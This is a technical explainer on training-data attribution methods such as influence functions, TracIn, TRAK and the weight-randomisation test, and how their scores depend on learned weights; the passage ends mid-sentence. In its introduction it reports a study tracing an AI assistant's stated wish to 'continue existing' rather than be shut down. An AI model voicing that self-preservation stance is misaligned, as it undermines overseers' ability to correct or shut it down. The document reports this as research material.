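# Whether training-data influence estimates depend on the weights a model learned

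## What an influence estimate measures

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a chosen model output. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, decide which data to keep, and judge whether a language model is reproducing training passages or drawing on something more general. The best-known methods are influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training.

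Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a language model on 365 million passages of web text and had it complete factual sentences. Given "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. Their attribution method then ranked all the passages by estimated influence and returned the top ten. The first was a short biography of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest, roughly, that the model may have learned from texts like this one that people named Alemayehu tend to be Ethiopian, and guessed the capital. But the biography also shares a rare first name with the question, which might be enough to give it a high score whatever the model had learned, and we can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

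The ambiguity matters because people draw conclusions about models from such lists. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues looked for the training texts behind an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, which included the statement that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty top-ranked texts all shared short strings of words with that answer. One was a news article about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), treats such thematic matches as a sign that a model has acquired higher-level concepts.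 That inference is justified only if the ranking depends on what the model learned.

### Removing one example

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which store whatever the network learns from its data. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training starts from random weights. At each of many thousands of steps, it computes the gradients for a few examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

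The natural way to measure one example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and seeing how the loss changes on the query (the input and output whose origin is in question). If the loss goes up, the example had been helping. Doing this for every example in the web corpus above would take 365 million more training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics. Suppose the trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra emphasis $\epsilon$, so that the best weights minimise

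$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives the rate at which the best weights shift, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and multiplying the shift by the gradient of the query $z_q$ turns it into a change in the query's loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_q) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

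The rightmost factor, the training gradient, is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The query gradient on the left measures how much the query's loss changes as the weights move in each direction. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss climbs as the weights move away from the minimum. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training examples' "resistance". A single example has more effect in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where moving the weights would raise the loss on many other examples.

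A network with two weights is enough to show what the correction does. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (2, 1) and example B has (0, 2). Multiplying each example's gradient by the query gradient entry by entry and summing the products gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. Dividing each product by the curvature before summing gives A 2.2 and B 4, which reverses their order.

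The same thing happens with real data. Koh and Liang trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then computed the scores for a test image of a 7 without the Hessian. Every training image of a 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. But many of the 7s were actually harmful, because by the model's measure they were very different from the test image. Comparing the pixels alone did no better at picking out the influential images. So even in a very simple setting, a training example's resemblance to the query is not a reliable guide to its influence on the model's answer.

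Papers differ on the sign of an influence score. In Koh and Liang's version, a negative score marks a helpful example, since giving it more weight in training lowers the query's loss. Many later authors instead define the score by the effect of removing the example, which amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ and reverses the sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, drop the minus sign from Koh and Liang's formula, so a positive score means that removal would raise the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) likewise uses a positive score for an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence. Anyone comparing two sets of scores has to check the sign convention first, because a mismatch makes identical rankings look exactly reversed. In what follows, a positive score marks a supportive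 example.

Koh and Liang tested the shortcut on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes that there is a single minimum and that training has reached it, and large networks satisfy neither condition. Their developers usually stop training early, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute the better-behaved Gauss-Newton Hessian and add a small constant that keeps the weights near their trained values. Researchers still dispute which counterfactual the resulting number approximates.

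### Variants for large models

The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so with billions of weights it is too large to store, let alone invert. The practical methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

Gradient similarity scores a training example by the dot product or cosine of its gradient with the query's gradient. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, also uses dot products but follows the training run. In its ideal form, it adds up every drop in the query's loss at the steps where the model trained on the example. Replaying each step is impractical, so the working version computes the dot product at a handful of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), multiplies each by the step size and adds the results. *Training Data Influence Analysis and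 Estimation* (2022), a survey, contrasts TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and tracks changes in the weights, with methods that estimate the effect of changing the training set. The two approaches can score duplicates differently. Deleting one of two identical documents may change nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, whereas TracIn gives credit to both.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as if it were a linear classifier whose inputs are gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it, which roughly preserves dot products, and applies a curvature correction in the smaller space. It then averages over several models trained on different random subsets of the data, because two runs that differ only in their random choices can produce models that behave differently, and the training data cannot explain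 that difference.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A further pass corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers.

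TrackStar, the method behind the Alemayehu example, rescales each gradient with statistics from the optimiser, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature using gradients from both the training data and the queries, and scales it to length one. The ranking depends heavily on this last step. Without the scaling and the curvature correction, Chang and colleagues found a passage stating the relevant fact among the top ten for 1.5% of their queries. Scaling alone raised this to 39.3%, and adding the correction raised it to 51.5%. Long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients, so without scaling they dominate the top of the list. However, Sindlinger and colleagues, who scaled their gradients in the same way, found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as a dateline from Buenos Aires. They attribute this to the scaling,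 which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the text is very short.

*Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that implements many of these methods for models with billions of parameters.

### Comparing scores with retrained models

Researchers usually measure an attribution method's accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed. They train a model on each of several random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on a query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS for the query is Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method's overall score is the average over many queries.

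Suppose a method estimates how four training examples influence some measure of the model's confidence in the answer. It gives invented scores of 3 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and -2 for D.

| Training subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.4 |
| B and D | -1 | 0.3 |
| C and D | -2 | -0.5 |

The orderings disagree only about which of the top two subsets comes first, and the LDS is 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size.

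Park and colleagues found that estimators based on influence functions had a much lower LDS than TRAK on image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model. Dozens of full training runs of a large language model would be too expensive, so Chang and colleagues used a cheaper check. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

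They also compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that uses no neural network and ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing one in the top ten for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on a passage from TrackStar's top ten raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage from BM25's. Park and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they removed texts and retrained. Removing TRAK's selections cut accuracy on the affected questions by 34%, more than twice the effect of removing BM25's selections or even the texts annotated as stating the fact.

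These comparisons are decent evidence that gradient methods pick up something word search misses, but they don't show how much of it comes from training. BM25 lacks both the learned weights and the network itself, including its layers and tokenizer, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

### Two ways a score can mislead

An influence score may depend little or not at all on the model's weights. BM25, for example, gives the same ranking whichever model is used. Gradient methods take the weights as an input, but their rankings may still depend on them only slightly. Shared words, text length and the network's architecture might determine most of the order, in which case an untrained network with the same architecture could rank the same texts similarly.

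A score may also depend closely on the final weights and still be wrong, because it can miss what happened earlier in training. If a model learns a common fact early, its loss on that fact is low by the end of training, so the gradients for that fact have shrunk. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason TrackStar retrieves fewer supporting passages for the most frequent facts. Garima and colleagues found that, on a small digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched their step-by-step scores better than scores from the final checkpoint did.

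LDS can't distinguish these failures, since a low value could reflect either. Even a respectable value doesn't rule out insensitivity, because texts that resemble a query often do support it. BM25 selects texts without using the model, yet removing its selections reduced the accuracy of Park and colleagues' model on the affected questions by at least 10%. Whether influence estimates depend on what a model learned is a question about insensitivity, and answering it requires a comparison in which the weights change but the texts and architecture stay the same.

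## How weights enter an influence score

Gradient similarity, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions all compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the query. The effect of the weights on that comparison is easiest to see in a single layer.

### One linear layer

A linear layer takes a list of numbers $a$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to give its outputs, $s = Wa$. During training, the network also computes an error signal $\delta$ for the layer, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each output rose a little. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $a_j$ and adds the result to output $s_i$. Raising that weight slightly therefore raises the loss at a rate of $\delta_i a_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is a table of every error entry times every input entry, known as an outer product:

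$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, a^{\top}.$$

For two examples with inputs $a$ and $a'$ and error signals $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the dot product of the gradients is

$$\sum_{i,j} \delta_i a_j\, \delta'_i a'_j = (a \cdot a')\,(\delta \cdot \delta').$$

For a training example and a query, the score is the similarity of the layer's inputs multiplied by the similarity of its error signals. The example gets a high positive score if its inputs resemble the query's and moving the layer's outputs in the same direction would lower the loss on both.

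This identity also saves computation, because the inputs and error signals are enough to compute the dot product. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes how to compute this product for every pair of examples in a batch from a single backward pass. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) similarly splits influence functions and TracIn into terms for how strongly the loss depends on each example's outputs and a term for how similar the two examples are in the model's representations.

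Many layers also have biases, which are numbers added to the outputs regardless of the input. A bias acts like a weight on an input that is always 1, so the input similarity is 1 for every pair of examples. In a small news classifier that Yeh and colleagues trained, only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, but the gradients for those 102, summed over the training data, were slightly larger than those for all the others. The biases hardly moved during training because the updates from different examples cancelled out. Yeh and colleagues left biases out of their later scores.

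### Softmax regression before and after training

Softmax regression is a classifier with a single linear layer, whose outputs it turns into probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ for the $K$ classes. With the usual loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, the error signal is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The layer's inputs are the raw data, so the input similarity doesn't depend on the weights, and anything the model has learned can affect the score only through the error similarity.

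If all the weights are zero, every class has probability $1/K$. For two examples of the same class, the error similarity is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\,\tfrac{1}{K^2} = 1-\tfrac{1}{K},$$

and for two examples of different classes it is

$$-\tfrac{2}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + (K-2)\,\tfrac{1}{K^2} = -\tfrac{1}{K}.$$

The untrained model's score is therefore input similarity multiplied by label agreement. Anyone could compute it from the dataset without a model, and ranking examples by it would still produce a sensible-looking list, with similar examples of the same class at the top.

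Suppose there are three classes and the query belongs to class 1. The trained model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the query, so the query's error signal is (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Three hypothetical training examples each have an input similarity of 0.2 to the query.

| Training example | Correct class | Prediction after training | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.133 | 0.0009 |
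| B | 1 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| C | 3 | (0.05, 0.65, 0.3) | -0.067 | 0.009 |

Before training, A and B have the same score, 0.2 times 2/3. After training, A's error signal is only (-0.01, 0.005, 0.005), because the model already predicts it almost perfectly. Its error similarity with the query is 0.0045, and its score is 0.0009. B's error signal is (-0.6, 0.5, 0.1), which gives an error similarity of 0.29 and a score about 64 times A's. C's score changes sign because the model misclassifies it as class 2, which is also the main wrong answer for the query, so a training step that makes class 2 less likely helps with both.

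Koh and Liang computed influence scores for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the error term, which measures how badly the model fits each training image, they overestimated the influence of many images that should have scored close to zero.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, each layer has its own inputs and error signals, and the gradient dot product adds up the layers:

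$$\nabla_\theta L \cdot \nabla_\theta L' = \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell \cdot a'_\ell)\,(\delta_\ell \cdot \delta'_\ell).$$

The inputs to a layer depend on the weights below it, and the error signals depend on the weights above it and on how wrong the final prediction was. Learning can therefore affect both how similar two examples' inputs are and how similar their error signals are. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes the gradient of a network's output as a list of activations (the numbers that units pass to the next layer), each multiplied by its potential effect on the output. An activation that two examples share therefore adds more to their similarity if both outputs depend on it.

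Random weights don't erase the similarity of the raw inputs, though. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) writes out the gradients for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. The dot product of the output gradients for two inputs is then

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = \sigma(Wx)\cdot\sigma(Wx') + (x\cdot x')\sum_l v_l^2\,\sigma'(w_l\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_l\cdot x').$$

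The part that comes from the hidden layer's weights has the raw input similarity $x \cdot x'$ as a factor. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, the sum runs over the hidden units that are active for both inputs. This sum can't be negative, so the weights can shrink or enlarge this part but never reverse its sign.

The part that comes from the output weights compares hidden activations, which also retain some of the input similarity. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives a formula for very wide networks with random weights, in which the similarity of two inputs' activations depends only on the inputs, not on the particular weights. For ReLU units without biases, each layer shrinks the differences between cosines but keeps their order. Input cosines of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 become activation cosines of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.83 after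 one layer, and the original 0 and 0.8 become 0.49 and 0.85 after two.

Something similar can happen in networks of ordinary size. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) ranked training examples by how similar their hidden activations were to those of a test example, using several measures of similarity. For some measures, the rankings from a trained network and one with random weights had a rank correlation above 0.7 on handwritten digits and on a table of vehicle data.

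### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot and colleagues gave a name to the dot product of two output gradients, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It differs from gradient similarity because it uses the gradients of the network's outputs and leaves out the loss. For a classifier with $K$ outputs it is a $K \times K$ matrix, $\Theta(x,x')$, and the dot product of the loss gradients is

$$(p - e_y)^{\top}\,\Theta(x,x')\,(p' - e_{y'}).$$

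The kernel measures how far a training step on one input moves the outputs for another, and the two error terms measure how wrong the model currently is on each input. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) splits the effect of a training step into the same components, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this split to the first token of a language model's response.

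Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a fixed function of the two inputs. This function depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights, so two very wide networks with different random weights have nearly the same kernel. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) attributes this to the law of large numbers: the kernel sums over so many units that their randomness averages out.

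The other result is that the kernel stays the same throughout training, under conditions that Jacot and colleagues verified for least-squares regression. The wider the network, the less each hidden activation has to change, but together the changes are still large enough to fit the data. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) notes that later work extended both results to other architectures, including convolutional networks.

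In this limit the kernel is a single number $\Theta_\infty(x,x')$ times the identity matrix, so the score becomes

$$\Theta_\infty(x,x')\;(p - e_y)\cdot(p' - e_{y'}).$$

This is the softmax regression formula with $\Theta_\infty$ in place of the raw input similarity. An infinitely wide network can learn to predict well, but its learning changes the influence scores only by changing which examples it still gets wrong.

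Some attribution methods don't use the errors. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much less certain a prediction would be without them. Their calculation uses the inputs and the kernel but no labels. They compute the kernel from the trained weights so that it reflects the representation the model uses. In an infinitely wide network, the method would give the same scores before and after training.

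### Feature learning

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. The hidden activations for inputs that need similar outputs become more alike, which researchers call feature learning.

Suppose a network stores two numbers for each word and outputs their sum. "Cheap" starts at (1, 0) and "inexpensive" at (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 and both give an output of 1. If the target output is 3 for both words, gradient descent on the squared error raises both numbers equally, and the vectors end up at (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. If the second word were "overpriced", with a target of -1, its vector would end up at (-1, 0) and the cosine would be -0.89. Before training, the cosine is 0 in both cases, because the network's input contains no letters or numbers that the words share. After training, an influence score computed from a layer that takes these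 vectors as input would be very different for the two pairs.

The vectors in this example change by more than their original length. If each word's vector had thousands of numbers instead of two, a much smaller relative change could produce the same output. This is roughly why the similarities stop changing in very wide networks.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives that the change in a model's features during fine-tuning is proportional to its prediction error. Training on an example the model already predicts well therefore does little to change which inputs the model treats as similar. The errors a model makes during training determine how its kernel changes, so the error similarity and the kernel are linked.

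It is less clear how much the kernel changes in a large language model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, and calls it reasonable to suppose that this influence is similar during pretraining. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned most of its features, so stability during fine-tuning is weak evidence about how much the kernel has changed since random initialization.

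### Shared tokens in language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token at each position. A layer has one input and one error signal per position, and its gradient for a text is the sum of their outer products. The dot product for two texts therefore compares every position in one with every position in the other:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\,(a_t\cdot a'_u)\,(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_u).$$

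With so many terms, this could differ greatly from a simple product of two similarities. But *LoRIF* (2026) found that attribution still worked to a meaningful degree after compressing each text's gradient at a layer to a single outer product. This suggests that one pattern of inputs and one pattern of errors often capture much of a text's gradient.

The input embedding layer looks up each token in a table with one row of weights per token. A row's gradient is zero unless its token appears in the text, so only the rows for tokens that two texts share contribute to the dot product of the texts' gradients. This holds whether the weights are trained or random, provided the model has a separate table for its outputs. Some models use one table for both, and then every row gets some gradient from the output side.

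The weights still determine how much each shared token counts. Yeh and colleagues measured the similarity of a trained model's gradients for the word "not" in sentence pairs containing it. The similarity was 0.34 for "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", each of which followed from the sentence before it. It fell to -0.05 when the second text instead used "not" in "not only started playing the piano".

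They also compared a training comment containing both "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and "end it" with two test comments that each contained "lazy" and "end". For the test comment that called someone "too lazy to remember anything", "lazy" accounted for about four-fifths of the score. For the other, which mentioned "the lazy days of summer" and urged the reader to end their life, "end" accounted for about nine-tenths. An untrained model would receive the same shared tokens, but it would not have learned to pick out the insult in one comment and the threat in the other.

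The embedding layer can give a score even to texts with no ordinary words in common, because many models add the same start and end markers to every text. Yeh and colleagues measured a gradient similarity on these markers alone of 1.15 for two sentence pairs with similar meanings and -0.05 for two unrelated pairs. They recommended using only the embedding layer for attribution. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute this in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They found that the middle attention layers gave better estimates in a range of language models.

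The output layer turns the hidden activations at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is softmax regression with tens of thousands of classes. In an untrained model with 50,000 tokens and nearly uniform predictions, the error similarity of two positions is about 0.99998 if they have the same next token and -0.00002 if they don't. Nearly all of this layer's contribution to the score therefore comes from pairs of positions with the same next token.

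The input similarity may favour shared tokens as well. Transformers usually add each layer's output to its input, so some of the current token's embedding reaches the output layer even with random weights. Influence scores computed from an untrained output layer would then tend to be highest for texts that share pairs of adjacent tokens.

Training weakens this preference. Once a model predicts common continuations with near certainty, their error signals are tiny, however many texts share them. Two examples with different next tokens can also have similar error signals if the model wrongly expected the same word in both, as with example C above. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the error signal has the same form when fine-tuning on whole responses. At each position, it points from the model's prediction to the correct token.

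Leaving out both token tables doesn't fully remove the effect of shared tokens. The error signal that enters the rest of the network is the output table's transpose times $p - e_y$. If the table is random, the rows for different tokens are nearly at right angles, so two positions produce similar error signals mainly when their next tokens match. After training, related tokens such as "doctor" and "physician" may have similar rows, which makes their error signals similar too.

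In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) excluded both tables so that shared answer tokens couldn't drive the similarity, but gradients for different question sets were still similar when the answers had the same kind of format, such as a choice among four options. The similarity must involve more than shared tokens, because gradients for answers labelled A to D also matched those for answers labelled 1 to 4. Shared answers like "True" could still have contributed through the error signals.

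### What the inverse Hessian adds

Influence functions place an inverse Hessian between the two gradients, and it is tempting to assume that this makes the score more dependent on learning. Koh and Liang's formula for a classifier with two classes suggests otherwise. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and all weights at zero, it reduces to

$$y_q\,y\;\,x_q^{\top} C^{-1} x,$$

where $C$ is the average of $x_i x_i^{\top}$ over the training inputs. This is label agreement multiplied by an input similarity that gives less weight to directions in which the training inputs are large. The correction has changed the ranking using facts about the dataset alone.

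Training affects the Hessian in this model because each example contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Examples the model is sure of contribute roughly 1/25 as much curvature as undecided ones, so the inverse Hessian amplifies gradients in the directions that only the sure examples had constrained.

The approximations for large models keep the same structure. If $A$ and $S$ are EK-FAC's two matrices for a layer's inputs and error signals, the score for one linear layer with a single position, before the further correction along each direction, is

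$$(a^{\top}A^{-1}a')\,(\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta'),$$

which is still an input similarity times an error similarity. If we applied this to the embedding table, each entry of $A$ would be the frequency of a token in the training data. A shared token that makes up one in 10,000 tokens would then count 1,000 times as much as one that makes up one in ten, before allowing for the constant that implementations usually add for stability. BM25 also favours rare words, though less steeply. A rare name like Alemayehu could therefore rise up the ranking because of the curvature correction, even in a model that had learned nothing about Ethiopia.

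Coarser approximations mostly change how much each layer counts toward the score. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that the first term of DataInf, a substitute for the inverse Hessian that takes less compute, resembles the plain gradient dot product with a different weight for each layer. These layer weightings can matter a good deal. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) divided the trainable weights of an image generator into 128 groups, computed scores from each group separately and found that their LDS varied widely. Changing the weighting can therefore make a score depend more or less on layers whose similarities come from learning, without changing the model.

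### What normalisation removes

Dividing each gradient by its length turns the dot product into a cosine. For softmax regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that this cosine equals the cosine between the inputs times the cosine between the error signals. They found that under both dot products and influence functions, a few training images with very large gradients ranked highest for many test images, often regardless of class, and that using the cosine removed this effect.

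But the length of a gradient can also reflect what the model has learned. In the softmax example, training separated A from B by a factor of 64. Normalisation removes almost all of that difference, because the cosines of their error signals with the query's are 0.982 and 0.984. C's cosine is 0.13. If the input cosines are equal, the order is nearly the same as before training, with A and B level and C last.

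With only one output, the error signal is a single number, and normalisation cancels everything except its sign. This is why Tailor and colleagues describe RelatIF, an influence function with this kind of normalisation, as independent of the labels when there is only one output. With many outputs, the direction of the error signal remains after normalisation and shows which wrong answers the model prefers. In deep networks, the cosine also reflects the features the hidden layers have learned, so normalisation doesn't make a score independent of the weights.

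### Architectural and learned components

The architectural component of a score is the part that stays nearly the same whatever random weights the network is given. It reflects shared tokens, matching labels and any input similarity that the random layers preserve. The curvature correction makes it also depend on how common each feature is in the training data. Much of this component comes from the texts themselves, but the architecture determines which similarities count and by how much.

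The learned component appears only after training. It reflects which examples the model still gets wrong, which inputs its hidden layers represent similarly, and which of the shared tokens matter in context. Scores from a single untrained network also contain some noise from its particular random weights. This noise belongs to neither component and shrinks as the network gets wider.

The distinction helps explain where a score comes from, but we can't find the learned component by subtracting an untrained model's scores from a trained model's, because the errors shrank during training and this reduced the scale of all the scores. For example A, the difference is 0.0009 minus 0.133, or about -0.132, and for B it is -0.075. Read as influence scores, these differences would mean that training had made both examples harmful to the query, when both still support it.

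The two components also interact. In a linear layer, the similarity between two inputs is multiplied by the similarity between their error signals, so if the inputs have zero similarity, the layer adds nothing to the score, however closely the error signals agree. In the embedding table, the shared tokens determine which entries can contribute, and the learned weights determine how much each one does.

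The architecture also affects what the model learns. From the first training step, an example most changes the model's outputs on inputs that the random network already treats as similar, and the features that develop may build on those similarities. So a trained and an untrained model could rank the same text first even if training strengthened the connection between that text and the query.

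## The weight randomisation test

Researchers first compared trained and untrained networks in this way to check saliency maps, which show the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision. People often judged these maps by eye. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that involves no trained model, draws very similar outlines. An outline of the bird in a photograph can therefore look like a good explanation of why the classifier answered "bird" without depending on anything the classifier learned.

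The weight randomisation test computes each saliency map twice, once from a trained classifier and once from the same architecture with random weights. If the two maps match, they can't show what the classifier learned.

### Saliency maps from random networks

The largest classifier in their main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights in stages, from the output down to the input, and computed a new map at each stage. Inception v3 took 17 stages. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on.

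The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, that gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give an entirely new map. Gradient maps from the deep networks also changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes almost the same gradient but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues also tested it on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps from the trained network and a copy with random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

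The architecture can explain this kind of result. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small random filter across the image and feeds the output into ReLU units. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map before any training.

Some methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the real image. Because of this multiplication, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomised. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the pixel scores, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation stayed similar, but when they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to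 zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Influence scores can have the same problem, because random weights may preserve much of the input similarity while scrambling the error similarity. Ranking training examples by the size of their influence could therefore give a different test result from ranking by signed influence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues more generally that a method can fail this kind of test for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

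### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that randomises the data instead of the weights. They shuffled the training labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained the same architecture until its predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

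Both networks have been trained, so this comparison tests whether a map depends on the real relationship between images and labels, which is a narrower question than the weight test addresses. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

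Gradient maps changed substantially under this test. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know about the labels. The integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign.

DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists this test in a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. According to the catalogue, researchers have reported it only for explanations that score parts of the input, though it could be extended to other kinds. Extending it to training-data attribution would take some care. Each training example's gradient depends directly on its label, so shuffling the labels would change the scores even of a model that had learned nothing. A fair version would have to train the two models on different labels but compute both sets of scores with the correct labels.

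The weight test avoids this complication because the data stay the same. DFKI considers the test applicable to any kind of explanation whose outputs can be compared for similarity.

### Ranking the training examples twice

Hanawa and colleagues adapted the weight test to training examples in a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2021. They were interested in explanations such as "this is a cat because it resembles these training images of cats". Their minimum requirement was that the choice of images should depend on the model. The procedure is as follows:

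1. Train a model, and set up a second copy of its architecture with random weights.
2. Choose a test input as the query and give it the label that the trained model predicts.
3. Score every training example against the query using the trained model, and rank the examples by score.
4. Do the same with the untrained model, keeping the query and its label the same.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.
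6. Repeat for many queries and average the results. The average should be close to zero.

A score that doesn't use the weights produces the same ranking both times and gets a correlation of 1. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a companion paper by some of the same researchers as the saliency study, justifies using rank correlation because people mainly use an explanation for its ranking. Rank correlation also suits influence scores because it ignores the drop in scale that training causes.

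Suppose two attribution methods happen to rank a training set of five examples in the same order with the trained model but in different orders with the untrained one.

| Training example | Rank, trained model | Rank, untrained model, method 1 | Rank, untrained model, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation for $n$ examples is

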